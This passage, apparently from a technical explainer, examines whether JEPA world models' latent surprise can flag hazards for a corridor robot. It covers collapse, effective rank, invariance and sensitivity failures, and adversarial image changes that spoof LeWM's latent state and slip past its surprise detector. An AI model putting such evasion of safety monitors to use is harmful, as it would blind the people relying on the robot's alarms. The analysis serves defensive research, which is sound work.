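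The accuracy figures also come from full-size frames of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. For the small computer a vehicle might carry, the researchers' main setting is 640 pixels wide. At that width, an obstacle 20 pixels wide shrinks to about 6, less than half the width of a patch.

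## How does representation collapse weaken surprise?

Even without collapse, an encoder can miss a small obstacle on the road, but collapse can make it miss hazards of any size because the latent states lose some or all of the variation that surprise measures. Engineers usually check for collapse with effective rank, an estimate of how many directions the latent states use.

### When all latent states are nearly the same

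Split the latent state of an observation $o$ into a part $c$ that is the same for every input and a part that depends on the input:

$$z(o) = c + \varepsilon\, g(o).$$

Total collapse means that $\varepsilon$ shrinks to almost nothing. If the predictor outputs $c + \varepsilon\hat g$, surprise is

$$\|\hat z - z\|^2 = \varepsilon^2\,\|\hat g - g\|^2.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, surprise is a ten-thousandth of its value at $\varepsilon = 1$, although the forecast $\hat g$ is no better. The prediction loss is the average surprise, so it looks excellent. At $\varepsilon = 0$, surprise is zero for every input.

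A surprise alarm fails once the differences between latent states are too small for the computer to separate from rounding errors. Before that point, the alarm would still work, because the threshold would shrink along with the differences and the most surprising frames would still rank highest. *JEPA for RL* (2025) reports that the average variance of the latent states drops below one ten-millionth in a collapse.

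Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SADL*, produced collapses in LeWM by training one model on four simulated tasks at once. With one software implementation of the network's attention layers, all ten runs collapsed without SIGReg, and five of ten collapsed with it. With another implementation no run collapsed, but all ten ended in a degraded state. The table describes the output of LeWM's image network for the collapse-prone implementation, after one pass through the training data:

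| Training | Share of output that differs between inputs | Effective rank | Prediction loss | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.01% | 33.2 | 0.078 | 21.5% |
| No SIGReg | 0.00% | 69.4 | 6.377 | 24.1% |
| SIGReg | 3.3% | 14.5 | 0.995 | 31.9% |
| SIGReg and SADL | 98.6% | 52.7 | 0.017 | 65.0% |

SIGReg failed to protect this output because it acts one step later, on the final latent state. A small network called a projector produces that state from the output. It first subtracts the batch average, which removes anything all inputs share before SIGReg can penalise it. SADL adds a penalty when the image network's output varies too little, and none of the ten runs with this penalty collapsed. The final latent state, from which surprise is computed, had collapsed less than the table suggests, since 36% of it differed between inputs with SIGReg alone.

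The prediction loss in the table doesn't follow the simple algebra. Random weights gave a lower loss than training with SIGReg, presumably because the untrained network's outputs hardly differ. But the fully collapsed runs had the highest loss, possibly because the projector divides by the spread of its inputs, which magnifies tiny offsets when that spread is close to zero. *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026), which trains JEPAs on recordings of brain activity, treats a prediction loss above 10,000 as a sign that a model has collapsed and then become unstable. A collapsed model can therefore have a low or a high average surprise, but in either case the score hardly depends on what the camera sees.

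### When only some directions survive

The squared distance between two latent states is a sum over $k$ perpendicular directions $u_1, \ldots, u_k$:

$$\|\hat z - z\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(u_i\cdot(\hat z - z)\bigr)^2.$$

In dimensional collapse, the encoder and predictor output the same constant along some latent directions, so those directions add nothing to the prediction error, whatever happens. Only changes along the other directions can affect surprise.

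Suppose the corridor robot's latent state consists of three numbers that represent a trolley's position, a door's angle and the floor's gloss. The model forecasts (2.0, 0.5, 0), but the next frame shows a wet floor, which the encoder represents as (2.0, 0.5, 1). Surprise, measured as squared error, is 1. If the gloss coordinate has collapsed to a constant, surprise is 0, and if it has shrunk to a tenth of its former scale, surprise is 0.01. A trolley 0.4 from its forecast position adds 0.16 in all three cases. A model that no longer represents the floor's gloss could therefore still pass a test with teleported objects.

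In real models, many latent directions still vary, but only slightly. Kang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models*, ranked the 192 directions of several LeWM-type models by how much the latent states varied along them. On TwoRoom, the hundredth direction had between 0.9% and 5.4% of the average variance, depending on a training setting. A hazard that shows up only along such a direction can be hard to detect among ordinary forecasting errors along directions that vary more.

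These measurements cover only ordinary footage, so a direction that looks unused is a warning sign but doesn't prove that the encoder would fail to represent an unfamiliar hazard. Such a hazard could move the latent state outside the usual directions, and surprise would then rise because the predictor has never forecast anything there.

### Why two models' scores are not comparable

If an engineer multiplies all of a model's latent states and forecasts by 10, every surprise score rises by a factor of 100, but the ranking of events stays the same. We therefore can't tell which of two models received the stranger event by comparing a score of 0.02 from one with a score of 2 from the other. Dividing each score by the total variance of that model's latent states removes this difference of scale.

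It doesn't remove differences in how models weigh one kind of change against another. Kang and colleagues analyse a linear encoder whose latent states have the same spread $s$ in every direction, which is what SIGReg aims for. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the physical states in the training data, a physical deviation $\Delta x$ gives the squared latent distance

$$\|A\,\Delta x\|^2 = s\,\Delta x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta x,$$

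where $A$ is the encoder's matrix. Quantities that varied little in training count for more. If the robots in the recordings were spread along the corridor with a standard deviation of 5 metres but drifted sideways by only 0.1 metres, an unexpected sideways shift of 0.1 metres scores as much as a forward shift of 5 metres. For an alarm this is a useful property, since a sideways slip is the more unusual event. But a model trained in a wide hall would give the same slip a much lower score, even if its latent states had the same total variance.

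Kang and colleagues therefore warn against treating latent error as a physical error shared across models, because each model has its own latent coordinates. In their experiments, the model with the lowest latent error was not consistently the best planner. Two other studies report similar mismatches. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares three saved versions of a reproduced LeWM. The version with the least accurate one-step forecasts was the best at reaching distant goals. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, corrected different parts of the forecasts in 16 combinations of model and task. In six of them, the possible actions were ranked better after the correction that left more latent error. All three studies measured planning, not how well surprise detects hazards.

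### How effective rank works

Effective rank leaves out scale and measures only how evenly the variation is spread. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the latent states along their $i$th principal direction, which is an eigenvalue of their covariance matrix. The variance shares and the effective rank are

$$p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad r = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr).$$

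Four equal shares give a rank of 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the sum in the exponent is $0.0295 + 3 \times 0.0461 \approx 0.168$, and the rank is about 1.18.

Signal-processing researchers introduced effective rank in 2007. It has been a standard check in self-supervised learning since RankMe, a 2022 method that uses it to choose between trained encoders without labels, because encoders with a higher rank tended to do better on later tasks. Quentin Garrido led the work on RankMe and later led the V-JEPA tests of impossible videos.

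RankMe calculates the shares from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances when the data are centred. In the example, the square roots are 0.985, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which give shares of about 0.77, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08 and a rank of 2.23 instead of 1.18. Of the studies below, *Drive vs. Decay* and the malware study use singular values, while the text model, *Sub-JEPA* and Kang and colleagues use covariance eigenvalues, so the two groups' ranks are not on the same scale.

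Because effective rank ignores scale, it can also miss a complete collapse. The shares of variance always add up to 1, even when the total variance is almost nothing, so rounding errors that spread evenly over many directions produce a high rank. This is why LeWM's fully collapsed runs had a rank of 69.4, compared with 52.7 for the healthy ones. Using effective rank to detect collapse therefore also requires checking the variance itself.

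### Rank and loss during training

Prediction loss can fall during both learning and collapse. In *Are Joint-Embedding Predictive Objectives Effective for Longitudinal EHRs?* (2026), which trains JEPAs on patients' health records, the loss fell throughout training while rank and variance stayed healthy. *Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining* describes a phase in which the loss drops quickly but the latent states remain useless for other tasks. This phase lasted thousands of steps with both images and sensor data. The paper attributes it to a target encoder that stays so close to the main one that prediction becomes trivial.

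Not every model recovers from early collapse, though that paper treats it as temporary. In *Clin-JEPA* (2026), another model of health records needed a warm-up phase before its encoder started to train. Two runs without the warm-up fell below the collapse threshold within 800 to 2,250 steps, and *Clin-JEPA* argues that further training could not have restored them.

De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, explain when a model escapes. In a linear JEPA whose target encoder is a moving average, they examine small disturbances around the fully collapsed state. Each direction grows or shrinks at rates $\lambda$ that solve

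$$\lambda^2 + (\beta + \sigma)\lambda + \beta\sigma(1-\mu) = 0.$$

Here $\beta$ is the speed of the moving average, and $\sigma$ is how strongly training pulls the direction back to zero. $\mu$ is the ratio of the force pushing the direction away from zero to $\sigma$. If $\mu$ is above 1, the last term is negative, so one of the rates is positive and the direction grows. If $\mu$ is below 1, the direction shrinks to zero. The number of directions that grow limits the rank the model can reach as it leaves the collapsed state, so the same theory covers both total and dimensional collapse.

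The outward push grows in proportion to the predictor's weights, while the inward pull grows with their square. Doubling the initial weights therefore halves $\mu$ and makes collapse more likely. The speed $\beta$ affects how fast a model escapes but not whether it does. Experiments across more than 800 training configurations on tabular data showed the predicted boundary between learning and collapse.

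Dinh and Vo (2026) show in *The JEPA Paradox in Language* how misleading training figures can be. They trained a JEPA to predict the latent states of missing words. A gap in a sentence often has several good completions, and the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of their latent states. The encoder can lower the error further by making those latent states similar, which is a step towards collapse.

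On held-out sentences, effective rank settled near 4.66 after about 2,000 steps, jumped at step 9,340, and later fell to 1.57. Meanwhile, training loss fell while held-out loss rose sharply. On the training sentences, rank rose to around 500, so an engineer who looked only at training data would have seen a lower loss and a much richer representation.

A fixed minimum rank would not have given an early warning either. Dinh and Vo successfully trained an image JEPA whose rank settled at only 4.7 to 4.85, although its latent states had 1,280 dimensions. The text model had a similar rank, 4.66, before it collapsed. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) states that training loss is not a measure of collapse, and checks both effective rank and a classifier-style readout on held-out data.

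### Higher rank is not always better

Once a model has avoided collapse, a higher effective rank can help or hurt. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, adding SADL to SIGReg raised LeWM's effective rank from 14.5 to 52.7 and doubled its planning success. Zhao, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-JEPA*, found the opposite. They applied LeWM's Gaussian penalty to small random subspaces instead of the whole latent space, which lowered effective rank in all four tasks. Planning success rose from 84% to 95% on TwoRoom and from 67% to 76% on the cube task, where rank fell most. It rose by 4 points on Push-T and 1 point on a reaching task, but both gains were smaller than the spread between runs.

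*Sub-JEPA*'s explanation is that such tasks need few dimensions. An agent moving between two rooms has only two coordinates, and pushing its latent states to fill 192 dimensions may add meaningless variation. By contrast, the models that Sun and colleagues rescued had trained only briefly and had too little variation. Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the two results together show that a higher rank is not always better. The LeWM-type models in Kang and colleagues' study had ranks between 74 and 111 out of 192, with no sign of collapse, and still differed in how well they planned.

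A study of scientific articles completely separates rank from useful information. In *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, Rabby and Auer (2026) divided 57,903 articles into parts such as claims, methods and results. Their JEPA had to predict the latent state of one hidden part from the rest of the article. They tested it by using each prediction to search for the right part among those of all the articles, which takes about 14.4 bits of information.

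The model recovered 0.00 bits, the same as random guessing. It still passed the usual checks, since a linear classifier could identify an article's field from the latent states with 87% accuracy. Effective rank ranged from 2.05 to 47.31 depending on which kind of part was hidden, but the information recovered did not change. The task was easy, because averaging the text features of an article's visible parts, with no training, recovered 14.28 bits.

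Whether a part of an article was a claim, a method or a result accounted for 99.61% of the variance in the latent states, and which article it came from accounted for 0.39%. In text features of the same articles before training, the article had accounted for 86% of the variance. Rabby and Auer prove that an encoder that outputs only the kind of part can solve the prediction task with zero error, because the predictor already knows which kind of part is missing. An encoder that also identified the article could reach zero error too, so the loss doesn't favor either encoder.

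A corridor encoder could fail in the same way, giving corridors, wards and lifts clearly different latent states but every floor condition the same one. Its effective rank would be almost the same whether or not it encoded a wet floor. Suppose the latent states vary equally along 50 directions, and the encoder adds another direction along which the state shifts by one standard deviation when the floor is wet. If one frame in 1,000 shows a wet floor, effective rank rises from 50 to about 50.01.

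Effective rank is still a useful warning sign of collapse. A sharp change in effective rank on held-out data is a good reason to stop and inspect a model, especially if the variance is also falling. However, effective rank cannot show that the encoder has kept information about any particular hazard.

### Does rank predict detection accuracy?

No published study appears to have tested whether a JEPA's effective rank predicts how well its surprise detects anomalies. The closest evidence comes from a different kind of model, in *Quantum-Assisted Generative Anomaly Detection* (Wijayasiri, Bacarreza and colleagues, 2026). The paper trained malware detectors on images made from harmless programs. The detectors combine reconstruction error with a second network's score for how realistic the input looks. Over ten runs, the version that drew its random inputs from a quantum processor had a higher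 effective rank than the versions with ordinary Gaussian inputs. After a final refinement step, it detected malware about as accurately as the Gaussian versions.

*Active Hypothesis Testing for Correlated Combinatorial Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that detection scores fall sharply once effective rank drops below a moderate level. That rank describes how noise is correlated across data streams, and the study involves no learned latent states, so it does not support using an encoder's rank to estimate how many hazards an alarm would catch.

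### Testing for one hazard

Comparing matching pictures of wet and dry floors requires a baseline, because two pictures of the same dry floor also differ slightly. The robot stands at a fixed point, photographs the dry corridor twice, and photographs it again after someone has wetted the floor. With $o$ and $o'$ for the two dry pictures and $o_w$ for the wet one, a simple measure of sensitivity is

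$$R = \frac{\|\mathrm{enc}(o_w) - \mathrm{enc}(o)\|}{\|\mathrm{enc}(o') - \mathrm{enc}(o)\|},$$

repeated at many places and summarised by the median. A value near 1 means that wetting the floor moves the latent state no more than taking the same picture again. Because $R$ is a ratio, it doesn't depend on the latent scale, so engineers can compare it between models. It also exposes total collapse, where both distances are rounding noise.

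A large distance doesn't guarantee that wetness has a consistent effect. Water might shift the latent state one way in a bright corridor and another way in a dim one. The engineer can check this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts "wet" or "dry" from the latent state, and testing it in corridors it wasn't trained on. The probe has to predict the hazard itself, because an encoder can keep enough information to predict a related label and still lose all the information that matters, as the article model does. If every wet floor in the training set has a yellow warning sign beside it, the probe may learn to detect signs instead of water. The baseline is again an untrained encoder, this time for the probe's accuracy.

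With equal numbers of pictures of wet and dry floors, an engineer can also use Rabby and Auer's variance breakdown to calculate what share of the latent variance the floor's condition explains. A tiny share suggests that a distance-based score will have trouble distinguishing wet floors from dry ones, but it doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a probe can sometimes read a weak direction reliably.

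Even a probe with perfect accuracy doesn't mean that surprise will rise. Let $e$ be the prediction error on the dry floor and $\delta$ the shift that the water causes. If the forecast is the same in both cases, surprise on the wet floor is

$$\|e + \delta\|^2 = \|e\|^2 + 2\,e\cdot\delta + \|\delta\|^2.$$

With an ordinary error of length 1 and a shift of length 0.1, the squared error lies between 0.81 and 1.21, so the shift can lower surprise as well as raise it. If the ordinary error has no preferred direction, the average is 1.01, a rise of 1%. The engineer therefore also has to run the predictor on both versions of the scene and count how often surprise on the wet version crosses the alarm threshold.

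## Can a dangerous input share an embedding with a safe one?

A dangerous input can share an embedding with a safe one in two ways. An encoder may give a wet floor the same embedding as a dry one, which researchers call excessive invariance. It may also respond far too strongly to a change nobody would notice, which is excessive sensitivity. Faint alterations to a picture of a staircase could then move its embedding to where the embeddings of level corridors normally lie.

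### How researchers found the two failures

Researchers first found that internal representations could be too sensitive to small changes in the input. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2015), Sabour, Cao and colleagues changed photographs too slightly for people to notice, yet a network's internal representation of each changed photograph came to resemble that of a photograph of something else. Earlier work had mostly tried to make networks give wrong labels.

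Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed the reverse. They changed what an image depicted while a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object gave exactly the same output for all 1,000. If $f(x)$ is the network's output for an image $x$ and $o(x)$ is what a person sees in it, the two failures are

$$\text{invariance: } f(x') = f(x),\ o(x') \ne o(x); \qquad \text{sensitivity: } f(x') \ne f(x),\ o(x') = o(x).$$

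An altered staircase picture that encodes as a corridor is both too far from the original staircase picture in latent space and too close to the corridor picture. Jacobsen and colleagues trace the invariance to the training objective, which rewards a classifier for finding enough features to predict the label but not for representing the rest. Similarly, a JEPA's loss can reach its minimum even if the encoder omits a feature that matters for safety.

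Making a network less sensitive to small changes can make it more likely to miss small changes that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits slightly so that people read them as different digits. On one set of these images, an ordinary network's labels matched the new human reading 80% of the time. The labels from five networks designed to resist small changes matched it between 27% and 58% of the time.

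Another network had a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy on the test digits under any change up to a certain size. When a researcher altered 50 digits by hand within that limit, the network's labels matched people's only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that changes within the limit never turn one digit into another.

The conflict arises because the size of a change in pixels doesn't reliably indicate its importance. A passing shadow may change the image of a corridor more than a wet patch does, so an encoder that ignores every change up to the size of the shadow also ignores the wet patch. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure without this flaw is as hard as solving the classification task.

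Later studies found such collisions in the large encoders that many systems now reuse. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) reports both failures in vision transformers. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched unaltered photographs for pairs that CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, placed almost together (a similarity above 0.95) while DINOv2 placed them well apart (below 0.6). Many of the differences that CLIP missed were therefore present in the images, and DINOv2 encoded them.

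DINOv3 also has collisions. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) produced images that were blank except for scattered specks. With DINOv3, 85.8% of these images matched a chosen kind of object more closely than they matched any of 999 alternatives. With CLIP, the figure was 94.1%. With an encoder for medical images, such specks had an average similarity of 0.51 to radiology reports, compared with 0.41 for the patients' real X-rays. An embedding close to that of a normal scene is therefore weak evidence that a scene is normal.

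### Small changes to LeWM's images

Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested whether LeWM has the same weakness in *Spoofing the Latent State*. LeWM plans by comparing its forecasts with the embedding of a goal image, which shows how the scene should look at the end. Imperceptible changes to that image cut planning success on Push-T from 87% to 32%. Giving the planner a picture of the wrong goal cut it to 18%, so the imperceptible changes caused most of the drop that a wrong goal did. Changes to the live camera frames were about as harmful, while random noise twice as large had almost no effect.

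Success also fell from 86% to 38% on TwoRoom, from 61% to 30% on a reaching task and from 70% to 54% on the cube task. The last drop is smaller partly because the cube started close enough to its goal in 73% of the episodes.

SIGReg gave no protection because it acts on whole batches of latent states and does not limit how far a small change can move any one of them.

LeWM's surprise score reliably flagged a single altered frame, because the frame did not match the model's prediction from the frames before it. With the threshold set to flag 5% of normal clips, the score missed about half of the clips whose alterations stayed consistent from frame to frame. Changes to the goal image could not raise the score, because the model never predicts that image.

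Bhosikar and colleagues had full access to the encoder's weights, and they altered digital files rather than objects in front of a camera. Their results show that the encoder is fragile, but not how easily an outsider could mislead a working robot.

### Noise without an attacker

Ordinary disturbances can do similar harm. In *Flow-JEPA*, Huo, Song and Luo (2026) added noise to parts of the background away from the agent and the objects it had to move. LeWM's average success rate over four tasks fell from 86% to 67%, although nothing relevant to the tasks had changed. They point out that preventing collapse does not make the predictor robust. If noise shifts a latent state from $z$ to $z + \delta$, nothing in LeWM's loss requires the predictor to forecast the same future from both.

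In *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, An, Wu and colleagues (2026) added noise to whole camera frames and measured larger losses, from 22 percentage points on the cube task to 75 on Push-T. Their noise was probably several times stronger than the random noise that Bhosikar and colleagues found harmless, which would explain the difference.

An and colleagues also propose a measure for each failure. The Invariance Radius tests for excessive sensitivity by measuring how far a model's forecasts from clean and noisy versions of the same scene drift apart under identical actions, relative to ordinary motion. The Separation Rate tests for excessive invariance by measuring how often forecasts from two different scenes stay further apart than that radius plus a margin.

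A collapsed model shows why both measures are necessary. Without SIGReg, LeWM's latent states were all nearly the same, so noise hardly moved them and the model had the smallest radius on TwoRoom. But it separated only 7% of scene pairs, compared with about 97% for the models trained with SIGReg.

The first measure also has a direct link to prediction error. If $e$ is the error of the forecast from the clean scene, $e'$ the error from the noisy one, and $d$ the distance between the two forecasts, the triangle inequality gives

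$$|e' - e| \le d,$$

provided both errors use the same later frames. A model with a small $d$ therefore raises few false alarms because of noise in past frames. In operation the next frame would be noisy too, and the bound does not cover that part of the change.

### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

A planner can produce a false match even when the images are clean. It searches for actions that minimise the predicted cost, which is the distance between the predicted final state and the goal's embedding. Suppose one plan has a true cost of 2, which the model predicts correctly, and another has a true cost of 5, which the model predicts as 1. The planner chooses the worse plan. The more plans it examines, the more likely it is to find one whose cost the model greatly underestimates. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) gives the same explanation for why a search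 on latent cost alone drifts away from the actions in the training data.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) reports that when planners adjusted actions by following the model's gradients, predicted cost fell during the search but the true distance to the goal did not. The widely used cross-entropy method seemed to avoid the problem. It samples a few hundred action sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, samples similar ones and repeats.

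Its apparent robustness depended on the task. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran the plan after every round of the search. On Wall, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30, while predicted cost kept falling. The success rate after 60 rounds was 0.28. On PointMaze, the task Agrawal and colleagues had used for their comparison, every problem solved during the search stayed solved. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plans failed on 14% to 68% of the problems solved earlier in the search.

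The model's own outputs hardly distinguished failing plans from good ones. Tian and colleagues measured this with the AUC, for which 0.5 is a guess:

| Score computed from the prediction | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |

These scores depend on a plan's predicted states, which the search has already selected because they look like success. Nearly all the failing plans had predicted end states as close to the training data as real frames are. Latent surprise could detect such a plan only after the robot had started to follow it.

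### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues address this by comparing the predicted states with the planned actions. During planning, a small inverse-dynamics network trained on real recordings estimates the actions between consecutive predicted states. If the planned action is to move a robot forward 50 centimetres, but the network estimates a move of 30 centimetres, the predicted states don't match the plan.

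The models in this study predict one latent state for every five actions, so the network cannot recover each action. Moving 1 centimetre and then 3 ends in the same place as moving 3 and then 1. On TwoRoom, the network explained 96% of the variation in the sum of the five actions but none of the variation in individual actions. The check therefore uses only the sum. For a plan of $H$ blocks of actions $a_t$, the mismatch is

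$$r = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\bigl\|g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\bigr\|^2,$$

where $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the actions in a block and $g$ is the network's estimate of it. The planner adds a weighted $r$ to the predicted cost of every candidate.

| Task | Best round of the ordinary search | Ordinary search, 30 rounds | With the check, 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
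| Cube | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| TwoRoom | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The check works where the other scores fail because the ordinary search selects for convincing final states, not for agreement between states and actions. The check's task is also easier than a detector's, because it only has to penalize bad candidates more than good ones for the same problem, by enough to reverse the model's mistaken ranking. It doesn't have to classify any single plan as bad.

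But once the penalty is part of the planning objective, the search can also exploit errors in the penalty. That may be why success on Wall with the check fell to 0.65 when the search ran for 60 rounds. The check also did not significantly help planners that rarely lost a solution, and in one such case success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Replanning after carrying out part of the plan reduces the need for the check on some tasks. With replanning, the check raised success only from 0.88 to 0.89 on Wall, but from 0.70 to 0.81 on Cube.

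Faulty data caused much of the trouble on Wall. The agent moved twice as far per action in the images as in the accompanying stored positions. The model learned both distances, and the search found plans that exploited the disagreement. Retraining on corrected positions raised success to 0.82 without any check, so the check had recovered most of the lost performance without anyone knowing about the fault. Penalising plans on which several predictors disagreed reached only 0.61.

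Measuring prediction error in latent space detects errors in the predictor, but not details the encoder has left out. If the encoder gives wet and dry floors the same embedding, a plan to drive across the water can have zero prediction error.

### Defences and their limits

Training on disturbed images reduces excessive sensitivity. When An and colleagues trained LeWM with added noise, it recovered much of its lost success. Of 108 models trained with different amounts of noise or none, 77 had a low enough Invariance Radius to pass their test, and all 77 still gave different scenes distinct embeddings. But those scenes differed in labelled coordinates such as an object's position, so the same training could still teach an encoder to ignore a faint gloss.

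Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to handle both failures in handwritten digits:

| Training | Correct after an imperceptible change | Correct after a change of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Against imperceptible changes | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Against both at once | 79.0% | 71.0% |

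Training against both was a reasonable compromise, but it required people to label 500 images whose meaning had changed. For a corridor robot, someone would have to supply pictures of each hazard.

These trade-offs concern a classifier's final answer, and embeddings may behave differently. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) shows that in ordinary networks, completely different images can easily have similar internal representations. Tramèr and colleagues note that the same work found such pairs hard to produce in robustly trained networks. Robust training might therefore make a JEPA's encoder less likely to give different inputs similar embeddings, though none of these studies tested such an encoder on hazards.

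Two changes to the predictor have also helped, although neither can restore detail that the encoder has dropped. Huo and colleagues replaced LeWM's predictor with one that learns to turn random noise into a whole sequence of future latent states, which raised average success with noisy backgrounds from 67% to 86%. Agrawal and colleagues trained a predictor on latent states and actions shifted in the directions that most increased its error. Gradient-based planning then matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time.

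Input checks act before the encoder. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest smoothing images, using coarser colour values, or checking that the goal image is consistent with the first camera frame, but they tested none of these. They also warn that attackers who know about a detector have often evaded it. Smoothing could also reduce safety by removing the faint gloss along with the noise. A second encoder offers another check, since Gupta and colleagues found that their nearly blank images were specific to the model they targeted, but it would not help with a hazard that both encoders ignore.

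Independent sensors avoid the shared embedding if their readings reach the monitor without passing through the camera's encoder. Altering an image cannot change what a wheel-slip sensor measures. But a second source of data does not protect a model that learns from both without comparing them. The Wall model received positions as well as images, and its validation loss looked normal even though the two disagreed by a factor of two. Comparing them directly would have revealed the fault before training.

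## Can pixel-level error fill the gap?

The corridor robot's camera records the gloss of a wet floor even if the encoder discards it, so measuring prediction error in pixels might reveal what latent error misses. Engineers can fit a decoder to a trained encoder, add a reconstruction loss while the encoder trains, or run a separate pixel-predicting model alongside the latent one. Of these, only the reconstruction loss changes what the encoder keeps.

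### A decoder fitted afterwards

Maes and colleagues fitted a decoder to LeWM to see what its latent states contain. The decoder takes the encoder's 192 numbers for a frame and produces an image made of 196 square patches. In the cube task, images decoded from predicted latent states kept the layout of the scene and the movement of the cube, but not the angle of the robot's gripper.

LeWM's encoder had already dropped most of the information about that angle before any forecasting. When a small network estimated the angle from LeWM's latent states, its estimates correlated with the true angle at only 0.21. The correlation was 0.92 with DINO-WM, whose frozen encoder keeps about 200 times as many vectors per frame, so the frames did show the angle.

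Fitting a decoder reveals that the encoder has discarded detail but can't restore it, because the encoder, the predictor and latent surprise all stay the same. If wet and dry floors share a latent state, the decoder produces the same image for both, and after training on mostly dry floors, that image will look dry.

An operator could still compare the picture decoded from the forecast with the next camera frame. This score uses the frame itself, so the data-processing inequality for latent states doesn't limit it, and the gloss would raise it. But so would the gripper's angle, the leaves outside the window and everything else the encoder has dropped. The score would be high in normal operation, which is the problem LeCun wanted to avoid by leaving pixels out of the prediction.

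### A reconstruction loss during training

A reconstruction loss penalizes the encoder for discarding visible detail, and it fully restored the random patch in Pendharkar's images. But Levy and colleagues found that protecting one feature can displace others. A pixel loss also gives most weight to whatever changes the most pixels by the largest amounts.

Van Assel and colleagues found that, for linear models, reconstruction is preferable when the irrelevant features are small, which in the simplest case means that they vary less than the important ones. In a corridor, the gloss on the floor is important but changes the picture far less than irrelevant features such as shadows, posters and passing people. Their result therefore probably does not support using reconstruction there.

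They also tested larger networks on photographs of 100 kinds of object, with pixelation, noise or blur added. Between the mildest and the most severe corruption, recognition accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for MAE, which learns by reconstructing masked images, and by 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, which use joint embedding. Sensitivity to corruption is a weakness in a classifier. An alarm might benefit from features that react to a dirty lens, but these tests measured only recognition.

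### A small hazard among moving leaves

A separate pixel predictor receives the camera frames directly, so it can react to details that the JEPA's encoder discards. Its score is usually the squared error averaged over the whole frame, so a small hazard may barely change it.

Suppose the robot crosses a courtyard and an object 6 pixels wide and 6 high appears on the paving. Colour values run from 0 to 1, and the forecast is wrong by 0.5 at each of the 36 pixels, a squared error of 0.25. LeWM's frames have 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all, so the object adds

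$$\frac{36 \times 0.25}{50{,}176} \approx 0.00018$$

to the average. Meanwhile, leaves that cover a fifth of the picture have a squared error of only 0.01 per pixel, because the wind moves them slightly. They add 0.002, about 11 times as much. If the score uses absolute differences instead of squares, the leaves add about 56 times as much as the object.

The table compares other ways of scoring the same scene. It assumes that the usual squared error is 0.0005 on the paving, and it adds a patch of faint gloss, also 36 pixels, with a squared error of 0.0025:

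| Score | Leaves | Object on paving | Faint gloss on paving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the whole-picture average | 0.002 | 0.00018 | 0.0000018 |
| Highest average in any 6-by-6 window | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| The same window, divided by the usual error there | 1 | 500 | 5 |

Taking the highest local average makes the object stand out, but the gloss still scores lower than the leaves. Dividing by the usual error, known as variance normalisation, makes both the object and the gloss stand out. It also makes the alarm less sensitive wherever the scene is normally busy, so the same object among the leaves would score 25 instead of 500.

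Normalising pixel error is harder on a moving robot, because the usual error comes from things like paving and leaves, which change position in the image as the robot moves. The model then has to estimate its uncertainty for each pixel. If that estimate is high for anything unfamiliar, dividing the error by it cancels the evidence that something unfamiliar is there.

A mask excludes the leaves by scoring only part of the picture. If the paving ahead fills a tenth of the frame, its average error is normally 0.0005, and the object raises it to about 0.0023. The gloss raises it by less than 4%, so detecting a faint hazard also requires normalisation. The mask also has to cover the right area. One that scores only the floor would miss the red lamp on the wall outside the X-ray room.

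### Surprise under noise and sensor failure

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* tests both kinds of score on faulty camera images. In simulated driving and navigation, DreamerV3's latent surprise grew with the strength of the noise added to its inputs. When surprise was unusually high, the agent looked for a subset of its inputs that gave lower surprise and ignored the rest. It kept earning high rewards in a stop-sign task as up to five inputs failed, but at least one input always worked, and the agent had practised with missing inputs during training.

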